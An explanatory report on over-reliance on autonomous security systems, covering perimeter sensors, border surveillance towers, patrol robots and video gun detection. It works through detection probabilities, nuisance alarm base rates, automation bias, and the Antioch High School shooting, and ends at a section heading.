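# Over-reliance on autonomous security systems: how they perform, how they fail and what depending on them costs

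## What autonomous security systems do, and what relying on them too much means

An autonomous security system is equipment that does part of the work of noticing, identifying, following or stopping an intruder without a person directing each step. Physical security, the protection of places, people and materials against intrusion, theft, sabotage and attack, relied on walls, locks and guards for most of its history. In the second half of the twentieth century, nuclear plants, prisons, airports and military bases added electronic sensors that raise an alarm when something crosses a boundary. More recently, companies have begun selling machines that do more of a guard's work, such as patrolling a car park, picking people out of video or, in some military settings, aiming a gun. Nearly all autonomous systems do one part of the job and leave the rest to people, so a site's protection depends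 on both.

### Four kinds of system

Sensor fences, which are lines of detectors along a boundary, are the oldest of these systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), training slides from the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons material, lists the usual types: microwave beams, infrared beams, electric-field sensors, detectors attached to the fence itself, and video analytics, which is software that searches camera pictures for movement. The machine's part is small. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), the US weapons laboratory that developed much of this field's method, teaches designers that a detection "is only a switch closure in a sensing circuit", which happens when a signal passes a set threshold. An operator in an alarm station then checks the picture from a fixed camera covering that stretch of fence, judges whether a person, a rabbit or the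 wind caused the signal, and calls the guards if necessary. The surroundings also matter, and according to a Sandia paper, *Design of a physical security perimeter fencing system*, designers often add separate fences to keep animals out, and strips of ground that staff must keep clear of vegetation and rubbish.

Camera towers with detection software automate more of the judgement. When US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) adopted autonomous towers as a permanent programme in July 2020, it planned to have 200 of them by 2022. Radar picks up movement, a camera takes images, and software analyses the images for people or vehicles, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP designates autonomous surveillance towers along southern border a "program of record"*. In The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol AI Is Always Watching* (2024), the surveillance researcher Dave Maass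 describes a slide from a CBP presentation in which a buried or hidden ground sensor alerts a tower, and the tower's software then identifies, classifies and tracks the object before handing over to agents. In June 2026, CBP placed a $71 million order with the contractor GDIT for towers that can track hundreds of targets at once, according to FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*. Agents still decide whether a track deserves attention, whether to send anyone, and what to do with the people they find.

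Patrol robots are wheeled or four-legged machines that carry cameras around a site. Their software steers, avoids obstacles and records, and some models also read licence plates or match faces, as 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports. A robot can flag something or play a warning, but it cannot detain anyone or calm an argument. A person watching remotely has to decide whether a flag needs a response, and a guard or police officer has to provide it. The Californian company Knightscope, which has won more patrol robot contracts than any competitor, now sells this human work too. In its March 2026 financial announcement, the company described its product as robots and software combined with remote human monitoring and its own guard force (Knightscope, 2026).

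The fourth kind is automated and remote weapons. A remote weapon station is a gun on a fixed mount that an operator aims and fires from somewhere else, through a camera. Software often detects movement, locks on to a target and keeps the gun pointed at it, while the operator decides whether the target is hostile and whether to shoot. In more automated designs, the software can also choose the target and open fire, so the operator decides only whether to switch that mode on beforehand or stop it in the seconds available. Mistaking a cow for a person is more serious in automatic mode than at a surveillance tower, because a shot cannot be undone, while a false alert from the tower only makes someone drive out to check.

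### Why organisations buy them

A guard patrolling a long perimeter can easily miss a short intrusion. If the guard passes a given stretch of fence once an hour and an intruder needs three minutes to get over it, the guard has about a one in twenty chance of passing during that time. A working sensor covers that stretch all the time.

Cost also favors autonomous systems. Private guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to an official figure that 404 Media cites. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four full-time guards, which comes to about $168,000 a year in wages. San Antonio's airport considered leasing a Knightscope robot for $21,000 a year, an eighth of that sum, but declined after a month's trial. The comparison overstates the savings, because a guard can question a stranger or hold a door shut, and an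 employer with a robot must still pay someone to do those tasks. Even so, the lower price would understandably interest a facilities manager who has to cut a budget.

Some buyers also cannot find enough staff. Axios' *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023) describes the spread of towers, about 300 by then, amid record border crossings and worsening staff shortages at CBP. This shortage makes it risky to rely too much on the towers, because an agency short of people to watch the border is also likely to be short of people to send when a tower detects something.

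### From detection to response

Stopping an intruder takes four steps. A sensor or a person has to detect the intrusion. Someone has to assess the alarm by finding out what caused it, whether by camera, by software or by going to look. The alarm has to be communicated, first to the alarm station and then to the guards or police who can act on it. Finally, the guards or police have to respond, arriving before the intruder has finished.

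Sandia turned this sequence into a method for designing and grading nuclear security in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and other high-risk sites later adopted it. The method counts a detection only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station, and the security staff assess it (Gordon and Wyss, 2005, *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*). If an officer ignores the alarm, no detection has occurred, even if the sensor worked. The National Nuclear Security Administration's slides likewise state that "There is no detection without assessment".

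Each step can happen only if the earlier ones did. The chance that all four happen is therefore the chance of detection, times the chance of assessment given detection, and so on down the line. Take a site where the sensor registers 95% of intruders, operators correctly assess 80% of real alarms, the message gets through 95% of the time, and responders arrive in time in 70% of cases:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.51

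Each of the four figures is respectable, but together they mean the site stops only about half of its intruders (0.51). The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving a link that is already good adds little. A perfect sensor would raise the result only to 0.53, while getting responders there in time in 90% of cases instead of 70% would raise it to 0.65. The calculation also assumes that the equipment is working. Government Technology, citing internal Border Patrol memos, reported that more than 30% of the agency's camera towers were out of order in 2024. If the sensors in the example worked only 70% of the time, the result would fall from 0.51 to about 0.35.

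Timing does more damage than the simple product suggests, as an early Sandia calculation shows. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, published a program that let a security planner estimate on a pocket calculator the chance of interrupting an intruder. For a single sensor the formula is

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(guards arrive in time, given an alarm)

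In the example, an imaginary saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors, with a corridor between them, to reach a vital component. A camera over the open ground has a 0.3 chance of detecting him, and the sensor on each door has a 0.97 chance. Communication succeeds 90% of the time, and guards take four minutes on average to respond. Despite the two good door sensors, the estimated chance that guards reach him in time is only 0.35.

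This is because of where the sensors are. When the saboteur passes under the camera, he still has 7.6 minutes of work ahead of him, and the guards need only four to reach him. By the time he has forced the outer door and tripped its sensor, he has 3.6 minutes left, and the guards usually arrive too late. The inner door's sensor goes off six seconds before he reaches his goal. About three quarters of the site's protection therefore comes from its worst detector, and the two door sensors alone would give only a 0.11 chance of interruption. When Bennett and Sasser raised the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance of interruption rose to 0.75. When they left the camera alone and cut the guards' travel time to two minutes, it rose to 0.91, because the alarm at the outer door now came early enough to be useful. Designers call the last point on a route at which an alarm still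 leaves the guards enough time the critical detection point.

Responders who reach intruders in time must still overcome them. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories' international training course, therefore defines effectiveness as the probability of interrupting the intruders multiplied by the probability of then overcoming them. A site's overall score is the lowest score on any route to the target, because a capable attacker is expected to look for that route. The chapter describes its classroom method of scoring a route as "now-discredited" and notes that practitioners would instead simulate a detailed attack plan.

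### The assumption behind the multiplication

Multiplying the figures for each step is valid if each figure is measured under the conditions that the earlier steps leave behind. In practice, planners multiply figures that different people obtained separately, such as from a sensor test and a timed guard drive. That works only if the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one does not change the chance of success at the others. Williams, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering*, note that the standard Sandia measures all depend on this assumption, and they count it among the method's weaknesses.

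Parts of a security system can fail together for ordinary reasons. A storm that blurs the cameras also slows the patrol car, and a power cut can take out a sensor, its camera and the radio mast at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly separate protections, and it can make backup equipment nearly useless. Two sensors that each fail 5% of the time will fail together once in 400 occasions if their failures are unrelated, but once in 20 if every failure comes from a shared power supply.

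Williams and colleagues tested the effect on a computer model of a fictional nuclear plant, cutting connections at random until the alarm station received almost no signals. Losing the power line to one junction box silenced every sensor wired through it. Over 64 runs, the number of signals reaching the station did not fall in proportion to the number of cuts. The paper demonstrates a modelling technique and gives no failure rate for any real site, but ordinary faults are enough to trigger the mechanism. Gordon and Wyss considered a deliberate version, in which an attacker first breaks into the computer network that runs the locks and sensors. They assumed that whoever controls the network can disable everything attached to it, so one successful break-in would eliminate detection at several layers.

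The steps also affect each other through the people who carry them out. If a site makes its fence sensor more sensitive to catch more intruders, the sensor will also report more foxes, and an operator who has already checked forty foxes that night may not look carefully at the next alarm. Detection improves while assessment gets worse, and neither the sensor's data sheet nor a short test with fresh staff would reveal this tradeoff.

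### Over-reliance and its opposite

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability in the actual conditions justifies. The concept is standard in research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, at the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

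*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), made the distinction between misuse and disuse measurable. When people work with an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, misuse is measured by how often they err when the aid errs, and disuse by how often they err when the aid is right. Which rate is higher varies with how the experiment presents the aid's advice.

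Whether an organisation relies on a system too much or too little depends on how much weight it puts on the system, compared with how the system performs at that site and what else is available, not on reliability alone. At the site that stops 51% of intruders, a manager who reads "95% detection" in the brochure and sends the night guards home is misusing the system, because it does not perform that well there. A manager at the same site who switches the sensors off because they miss so many intruders, and goes back to one patrol an hour, is probably making a worse mistake. Even the 95% figure needs care. Sandia National Laboratories tells its trainees that a detection probability is useless without a good description of the test behind it.

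According to Parasuraman and Riley, alarms raised when there is no threat are a common cause of disuse. They often occur because designers set the sensitivity without considering the base rate, meaning how rarely the real event occurs compared with everything else that can trip the sensor. Security engineers call any alarm not caused by an intruder, such as one set off by wind or an animal, a nuisance alarm. They call it a false alarm only if nobody can find the cause, as when the operator's screen shows an empty field and no explanation turns up. An alarm set off by a rabbit the operator can see is not false in this sense, because the sensor worked correctly. Psychologists use "false alarm" for both kinds.

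The two habits that matter most in misuse are automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, whether the machine gives a wrong alert or no alert at all. Complacency is checking a system less often because it has usually been right. An operator shows automation bias by dispatching a patrol because the software labelled a shape "person", without looking at the picture. An operator has become complacent if they stop glancing at the quiet cameras after months in which the software caught everything.

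Both habits grow out of trust. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. Trust beyond that is overtrust, and trust short of it is distrust. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload and time pressure also affect what people do. An operator monitoring several hundred sensors may doubt the software and still go along with it because there is no time to do anything else.

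This applies with more force to organisations. Once a company has cancelled the night patrol, the site depends on its sensors, even if the remaining staff distrust them. Parasuraman and Riley used a separate term, abuse, for automating a task without due regard for the people around it, so that their jobs become the tasks the machine doesn't do. They warned that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse of automation by operators.

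## How sensors detect intruders, and why most alarms are not intruders

Whether people trust a sensor too much depends on how many intruders it detects and how many alarms it raises for other reasons. Perimeter sensors detect people indirectly, by measuring something at the boundary, such as vibration, a radio field or a beam of light. People change these readings, but so do wind, rabbits and thawing ground.

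### What each sensor measures

Fence sensors use a cable tied along the mesh, which flexes when someone climbs or cuts the fence. Flexing produces a small electrical signal in a coaxial cable and alters the light passing through a fibre-optic one. A processor then checks whether the disturbance is strong enough, at the right frequency and repeated often enough to look like a person. *Design and Evaluation of the ReKon* (Dabling, Andersen and McLaughlin, 2013) describes a cable that also locates the disturbance to within three metres, by sending electrical pulses down the line and timing the reflections. ReKon was a prototype barrier that Sandia and the manufacturer Kontek built and tested in New Mexico, and Kontek paid for the work.

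Wind, hail, heavy rain and animals also flex a fence. *Cold Regions Performance of Optical-Fiber and Pulsed Near-infrared Intrusion Detection Systems* (Peck, 1994) describes a ten-month US Army trial in Vermont in which a flock of robin-sized birds fluttering on top of the fence set off five alarms early one July morning.

The US military design standard *UFC 4-021-02NF* (Unified Facilities Criteria, 2006) lists two main advantages of buried cable sensors, which are that they are invisible and follow the terrain. One type is an optical fibre laid under a few centimetres of soil or gravel, where footsteps move it slightly. Another is ported coaxial cable, whose outer shield has gaps that let a radio field leak out above and below ground, and a body entering the field disturbs it. *First line of defence* (2004), in the trade magazine IFSEC Insider, names moving surface water and metal objects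 as the only consistent causes of nuisance alarms with ported cable. Changes in the soil's conductivity also alter the readings.

Geophones, which are buried vibration sensors, pick up footsteps and vehicles from several metres away. They also pick up trains, road traffic, low-flying aircraft and quarry blasts, so they suit only sites with little background vibration.

A microwave sensor has a transmitter at one end of a cleared strip and a receiver at the other, and a person walking between them changes the strength of the received signal. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares this invisible field, which can be several feet deep, with a taut-wire fence, whose wires show exactly where detection happens. An intruder can only guess where the microwave field ends, but its breadth also means that people or vehicles moving just outside the protected strip can set it off. The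 ground also has to be flat and clear.

Infrared sensors are either active or passive. An active sensor sends beams between two posts and raises an alarm when something blocks them. The one on ReKon raised an alarm only when two beams were blocked, so that a large insect could not trigger it. Fog, snow, tall grass and small animals can block beams, and a low sun can blind the receiver. A passive sensor responds to the heat of a moving body, so it is prone to false alarms from sun-warmed objects.

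Radar covers the most ground. It sends out radio waves, works out an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, and detects motion from the shift in the echo's frequency. This range lets the border towers described earlier watch open country rather than a line. Radar also picks up cows, swaying branches and passing cars, so operators rely on software or a camera to sort the tracks. A ridge or a gully can hide a person completely.

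### What a quoted detection probability means

Manufacturers usually quote a single detection rate. IFSEC Insider gives 99% as typical for outdoor sensors and calls anything under 95% unacceptable. These rates are based on test intrusions, and the number of tests limits the rate anyone can claim.

Suppose a sensor registers a share p of all intruders of a certain kind. If the tests are independent, the chance that it registers n of them in a row is pⁿ. After a clean run, testers look for the lowest value of p that remains reasonably believable. By convention this is the value at which a clean run would have happened only 5% of the time:

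pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a sensor detects the intruder in all 30 tests, the results support a detection probability of about 0.90 at 95% confidence, not 1.00 (0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905). A sensor that missed one intruder in ten would still pass all 30 tests about 4% of the time. The 0.90 is a lower bound, so the sensor may be much better. Sandia tells trainees that the figure mainly means nobody has done enough testing to prove a higher one.

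Turning the formula round gives the number of clean tests that a claim needs:

| Claimed detection probability (95% confidence) | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

A sensor with a quoted detection rate of 99% must detect 299 staged intrusions without a miss to support that figure at the usual 95% confidence level, and the result covers only one kind of intruder in one set of conditions. Repeating the test in each of 100 zones would take 29,900 intrusions. A site that tests each zone a few times a year can find a broken sensor, but it cannot confirm a 99% figure for any one zone.

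Sandia warns designers that salesmen often quote a detection probability of 0.97, but the true figure depends on the installation, the weather, the sensitivity setting, and the intruder's skill and equipment. It advises installing the sensor in the same environment as the site and testing it with people as capable as the expected attacker.

In *Operational Performance Testing of Fence-Mounted Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems*, Blount, Malone and Miller (1991) surveyed US military users and concluded that security staff were not equipped to check manufacturers' claims. The rigor of testing could vary between sites, and results could differ even between staff at the same site. They also objected to recording only "alarm" or "no alarm". A sensor may barely pass at one fence panel and pass comfortably at the next, but both results are recorded the same way, so a weak spot goes unnoticed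 until it fails. They built a mechanical climber that applied a measured load to the fence, and based their standard intruder on a woman weighing about 103 pounds (47 kg) because lighter climbers are harder to detect.

### A winter in Vermont

Peck's trial shows how far one sensor's detection probability can move. From October 1992 to July 1993 the Army ran two makes of optical-fibre sensor, each in a fence-mounted and a buried version, along with one set of infrared beams. On 25 days staff carried out controlled intrusions. For the buried cables, the same person walked across the bed 24 times over soil and 24 times over gravel on most test days. One of the buried systems gave these results:

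| Date | Ground | Detected on soil | Detected on gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Damp, no snow | 63% | 100% |
| 15 December | Frozen soil, thin snow | 0% | 100% |
| 19 January | Frozen soil, about 14 cm of snow | 0% | 88% |
| 2 February | Frozen soil, about 19 cm of snow | 0% | 0% |
| 13 April | Thawed and damp | 100% | 100% |

Frozen soil and stiff layers of snow changed the motion that reached the cable, so the signal no longer met the processor's criteria for an alarm. Staff raised the sensitivity to its maximum on 2 February, but this made no difference. A manufacturer could have quoted any detection rate from 0% to 100% for this sensor and cited a real test. Even the 13 April test, in which the sensor detected all 24 crossings, supports a detection probability of only about 0.88 at 95% confidence.

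The other buried system did worse, detecting at most about half of the crossings on soil and none in hard, dry summer ground. This was partly an installation fault, because its cable lay as deep as 18 cm and the maker recommended 5 cm in soil. Because of that fault, and because the first system was a prototype, neither set of figures describes what those companies later sold. But the results do show that an acceptance test in April would not have predicted performance in January.

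The infrared beams detected every walking intruder in tests all winter. However, once snow covered the lowest beam, the system went into continuous alarm, in one case from 12 February to 2 March. Peck could still count detections during these periods by watching an indicator light on the upper beams' equipment. A guard in an alarm station would have had only the continuous alarm, with no sign that anyone had crossed, so the sensor would have been useless to the guard for weeks.

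### What sensitivity costs

IFSEC Insider notes that a site can raise a sensor's sensitivity until it detects every intruder, if it accepts an exceptionally high rate of nuisance alarms. A detection probability is therefore incomplete without the nuisance alarm rate at the same setting.

The Vermont trial showed this trade-off. After the thaw, the buried system detected all 24 walkers on soil, but it raised 115 nuisance alarms the next day and 213 on 17 April. The staff turned its sensitivity down in stages through the spring. By 29 June, at a setting of 4.5 on a scale that ran to just above 9, it detected only 8 of 24 crossings on dry soil. When they raised the setting to 7.5 the same day, it detected 18 of 24.

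Better equipment can reduce the trade-off between detection and nuisance alarms, but not remove it. Peck had both makes of fibre sensor on the same fence, and on 17 April one raised 405 nuisance alarms and the other none. Some of the difference came from a plywood panel that held the noisier system's processor and shook in the wind. The quieter system also appeared to miss more of the test taps on the fence, so a buyer who compared only nuisance alarm rates would have chosen it without knowing that it might detect less.

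Many nuisance alarms are unrelated to the threshold. In February, temperatures below −25°C set off the electronics of the second buried system, which raised 241 alarms in one day. Test walks five days earlier and two days later did not trigger it. Between April and July, small birds caused 65 of the infrared system's alarms and a crow caused 19. The maker later blamed a defective resistor for at least some of the bird alarms.

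On 6 August 2012, someone hung a sign on the fence at ReKon without fastening it properly. The fence sensor raised 548 alarms over the 98.8 days of monitoring, and Dabling and colleagues attributed 383 of them to the sign moving in the wind. In the 24 days of June before monitoring began, which had a similar spread of wind speeds, the sensor had raised one unexplained alarm.

That is why designers add the animal fences and cleared strips described earlier. The drawback, according to the Sandia paper *Design of a physical security perimeter fencing system*, is that the perimeter takes up more land than the owner wants. A warehouse on a city street doesn't have room for this, though a nuclear site usually does.

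### Combining two sensors

Designers can also combine sensors. In an OR arrangement, either sensor can trigger an alarm. In an AND arrangement, both must go off within a set time. Unified Facilities Criteria calls OR the more secure choice and recommends AND where nuisance alarms are a concern.

The standard works through an example with a sensor on a fence and a buried cable behind it, each with a detection probability of 95%. An intruder escapes an OR system only if both sensors miss:

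0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so detection = 99.75%

An AND system needs both sensors to detect the intruder, so detection falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The Unified Facilities Criteria describes this example as an academic case study. The Defense Department has since cancelled the edition containing it, and the current one is *Electronic Security Systems* (2025).

The 99.75% holds only if the two sensors' misses are independent. If the buried cable misses half of the intruders whom the fence sensor has already missed, rather than 5%, the pair detects only 97.5%. If the same conditions always defeat both, the second sensor adds only nuisance alarms. At the Vermont site, frozen ground disabled both buried fibre systems on 2 February, so joining them by OR would still have detected nobody that day. Proving 99.75% directly would take nearly 1,200 tests without a miss, so designers normally calculate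 it, which leaves the assumption of independence untested. That assumption is more likely to be roughly true if the two sensors work on different physical principles.

The nuisance alarm rate of paired sensors also depends on whether their triggers are independent. If each sensor produces one nuisance alarm a day, a system that alarms when either triggers (OR) produces two a day. A system that alarms only when both trigger within 30 seconds (AND) would produce about one every four years if the causes were unrelated. A gale that shakes a fence and blows branches through a microwave field would set off both sensors far more often than that.

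ReKon tested these ideas on a real barrier. It had a fence sensor, infrared beams across a gap left for maintenance, prototype seismic sensors in the ground, a camera with motion-detecting software, and an optical fibre to detect vehicle impacts. When an alarm from any one sensor counted as a detection, the system detected all 173 staged attacks. But 120 of those attacks went through the maintenance gap, where the infrared beams alone detected everyone. The testers tried each of the other methods only one to five times, and Dabling and colleagues had too little data to calculate an overall detection probability.

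The OR system also raised 8.86 alarms a day that no intruder had caused, on one short section of barrier. That figure excludes alarms from the loose sign, which would have raised it to about 12.7. The seismic sensors produced more than three quarters of the 8.86, mostly from causes nobody could identify. The test site was near an explosives range.

Sandia then compared three ways of turning the sensor readings into alarms, using the 133 attacks that involved the fence or the infrared beams:

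| Method | Attacks detected | Alarms per day with no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| OR: fence sensor or infrared beams | 133 of 133 | 1.78 |
| AND: one of these plus the camera or ground sensor within 30 seconds | 95 of 133 | 0.16 |
| Machine learning on the detailed sensor data | 132 of 133 | 0.02 |

The AND rule, which required the camera and the ground sensor to confirm each alarm, cut alarms by about nine tenths but missed more than a quarter of the attacks. It missed them because both sensors often failed when an intruder moved in an unusual way. The ground sensor also broke down for a full day of other tests that Sandia used to compare the methods. Some of Sandia's own specialists had warned at the design stage that the rule would combine the sensors' weaknesses as well as their strengths.

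The machine-learning result seems to avoid the trade-off. Staff watched video of past events and labelled each one as real or nuisance. The software used those labels to learn how to weigh each sensor's signal together with the weather, instead of following a fixed rule. It could therefore accept a strong signal from one sensor without confirmation from the others. Over the monitoring period it passed on only two alarms without a human cause, both from rabbits lingering in the gap.

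The figure should be discounted somewhat. The team could only run the software after the fact, because the makers of the fence and infrared sensors did not release the detailed data in real time. The team also added 21 invented events to the training data to cover missing situations, including types of attack that appeared in the tests. Without those 21 events, the software missed 10 of the 127 events that people caused during monitoring, up from none. A site that failed to anticipate a type of attack would be more likely to get this weaker result. Still, detecting 117 of 127 events with five nuisance alarms is much better than the result from the AND rule, which missed 24 of 140 in the same period.

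### Why almost every alarm is a nuisance alarm

Even a good sensor raises mostly nuisance alarms if intrusions are rare. Take a perimeter of 100 zones, each with a sensor that detects 95% of intruders and raises one nuisance alarm a day. Over a year it produces 100 × 365 = 36,500 nuisance alarms. If one real intrusion happens in that year, the expected number of real alarms is 0.95. The share of alarms that are real is

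0.95 / (0.95 + 36,500) ≈ 0.000026

or about 1 in 38,000. The sensor's 95% and this share answer different questions. The first is the chance of an alarm given an intruder, and the second is the chance of an intruder given an alarm. Someone who reads "95% detection" as "95% of alarms are real" is wrong by a factor of more than 36,000.

Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter. Improving detection from 95% to 99% moves the answer only from 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 37,000. Fewer nuisance alarms or more intruders change it a great deal:

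| Nuisance alarms per zone | Per year, 100 zones | Real alarms, one intrusion a year | Real alarms, ten intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 36,500 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| One a week | about 5,200 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 550 |
| One a month | 1,200 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| 0.02 a day (ReKon's machine learning) | 730 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 78 |

These rates are realistic. A US Department of Veterans Affairs specification, *Intrusion Detection* (2018), allows at most one a week in the first 60 days after installation. IFSEC Insider gives one a month for a typical high-end sensor and several a day for cheap ones. For half of all alarms to be real at a site with one intrusion a year, each zone could have only one nuisance alarm in about 105 years, and no trial described here came close to that. But the same 100 zones on a stretch of border with 20 crossings a day would give 19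 real alarms and 100 nuisance alarms daily, so about one alarm in six would be real. Only the base rate differs, so a system's record on a busy border is a poor guide to the share of its alarms that will be real at a quiet power station.

The sensors are still useful. In the first example, the chance that an intruder is crossing a particular zone in a particular minute is about 1 in 53 million. When that zone's sensor goes off, the chance rises to 1 in 38,000, nearly 1,400 times higher. An intruder is still very unlikely, but the alarm shows an operator where to look. At 100 alarms a day across the whole site, there is one every 14 minutes, which one person with good cameras could probably check. An alarm like this justifies looking at a camera image, but not sending armed guards, let alone letting a machine act by itself.

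Nuisance alarms also come in bursts, which the yearly average does not show. The noisier fence system in Vermont raised 317 alarms on 13 November and none the next day. On its worst day in April, it raised 405 alarms from a single stretch of fence, about one every three and a half minutes, and a storm can affect many stretches at once. An alarm from a real intruder that day would have been one among several hundred.

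## How software decides what a camera has seen

When a fence sensor raises an alarm, an operator looks at the camera picture and judges whether it shows a person. With video analytics, software sorts the pictures first, often without any other sensor, and the operator sees only the ones it selects. The site's misses and nuisance alarms then depend on how the software sorts pictures and on what people do with the results.

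### From a frame to an alert

A security camera produces a series of still pictures, called frames, often 15 a second. A detector, usually a neural network, processes each one. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune until its output matches the labels on a large collection of example pictures. For each frame, the detector lists candidate objects, each with a rectangle marking its position, a class such as "person", "dog" or "handgun", and a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits that class.

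The software drops every candidate that scores below a set threshold. One object often produces several overlapping rectangles, so the software keeps only the highest-scoring one. Tracking software then links rectangles that nearly coincide in successive frames into a track, which it treats as one object. Tracks let a site set rules, such as raising an alert only if a person stays in view for a full second or crosses a line drawn on the picture. The alert is a message to a reviewer, usually with an image or a short clip.

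Tracking is necessary because one camera, at 15 frames a second, produces about 1.3 million frames a day. If a detector mistook something for a gun in only one frame in a million, and every mistake raised an alert, each camera would raise about one false alert a day. Requiring a match in several successive frames removes brief errors, such as those caused by a glint of light, but not errors caused by an object that looks like a gun for several seconds.

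Extra frames also do less to prevent misses than they would if each frame were independent. Successive frames share the same light, angle and distance, so a detector that fails on one will usually fail on the next. Suppose a gun is in view for two seconds, or 30 frames, and the detector finds it in 40% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing it in all 30 would be 0.6³⁰, or about 1 in 4.5 million, but the real chance is much higher.

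Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in video from a customer's existing cameras, says in a press release that one ordinary graphics card can handle 55 high-definition streams at 15 frames a second. It also says that its monitoring staff can verify a detection in as little as three seconds, and that the system can call police or lock doors two seconds later.

### Where to set the threshold

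Suppose a school tests a gun detector on 100 staged clips of a person holding a gun, and on a week of ordinary footage containing 10,000 harmless objects in people's hands. These invented figures show what might happen as the school raises the threshold:

| Threshold | Guns missed, out of 100 | Harmless objects flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 260 |
| 0.70 | 21 | 55 |
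| 0.90 | 46 | 6 |

Every row shows the same detector at a different setting. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it finds 97% of guns, or that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless object in a thousand, but no single setting achieves both.

The best threshold depends on who receives the alerts. At 0.50 the school gets about 37 nuisance alarms a day, which a reviewer could clear in a few minutes. If alerts went directly to armed police, even the six a week at 0.90 would be too many. Omnilert favours sensitivity. In a statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

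The chance that an object with a given score is a gun also depends on how common guns are. A score of 0.9 might mean a 90% chance in a test collection where half the pictures contain guns. In a school where one handheld object in 10,000 is a gun, the same score would then mean a chance of about 1 in 1,100.

### Why test scores do not carry over to a site

Developers usually test a detector on pictures held back from its training collection. These tend to come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures, so the score measures how well the software handles similar conditions. Hasan and colleagues (2021) found in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the collection they were trained on and poorly on others. General-purpose detectors not specialised for pedestrians handled the change better.

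The effect of distance is the easiest to calculate. A camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, which gives 96 pixels per metre. A 20-centimetre handgun is then about 19 pixels long. At 30 metres it is about 6 pixels long, and a phone or a glove would look similar. A standing adult at that distance is still more than 50 pixels tall, so a camera that can detect people may not be able to show what they are holding.

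Darkness and weather take away more detail. In low light a camera either amplifies the signal, which adds speckle, or holds its shutter open longer, which blurs anything moving. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues added artificial blur, noise, fog, frost and snow to three standard test collections, one of them of street scenes. Standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance. Training them on restyled copies of the training pictures as well as the originals recovered a good part of the loss. Developers now train on much larger and more varied collections, so a current product may lose less, but a buyer can find out only by testing it at the site.

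Unusual postures cause trouble for the same reason, because most people in training pictures are standing or walking. The simpler camera software at the ReKon barrier also had trouble with unusual movement.

Objects that the developers never included are even harder to identify. A detector trained on ten classes can only assign a new object to one of the ten or miss it. Border towers have mistaken people for cattle, and a gun detector trained on few images of shiny packets may score one as a gun. ReKon's machine-learning software showed the same weakness when Sandia left the invented events out of its training.

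Testing for all this at a site takes a lot of work. By the formula in the previous section, a claim of 95% detection needs 59 staged tests without a miss. To support that claim by day and night, in clear weather and rain, and near the camera and far from it, a school would have to run 59 tests for each of eight combinations, or 472 for one camera.

### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding others before killing himself. The school's Omnilert software raised no alert before the shooting. The district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract for the software in 2023, according to Gizmodo.

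The district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras. Omnilert says its software could not have detected the gun. In a statement that WPLN News published, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. It also said that, as far as it knew, the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he began shooting.

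On either account, the detector never had a usable picture, so its accuracy on good pictures was irrelevant. If the cameras covered equal areas without overlapping, and a quarter of them ran software that recognised 95% of visible guns, the system would detect a gun that appeared in one random spot only about 24% of the time (0.25 × 0.95). If the gun stays hidden until the first shot, even perfect coverage gives almost no warning.

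Omnilert points out that the system later raised alerts on the guns of police officers entering the school, including on the cafeteria camera. This shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun held in clear view, but not whether it would have detected a handgun at the distance the district described.

A student whom the gunman wounded sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the student argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits on camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has ruled on the claim. Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras. The district has since added the software to more cameras and a second detection system, from Evolv, to all its middle and high schools.

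### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

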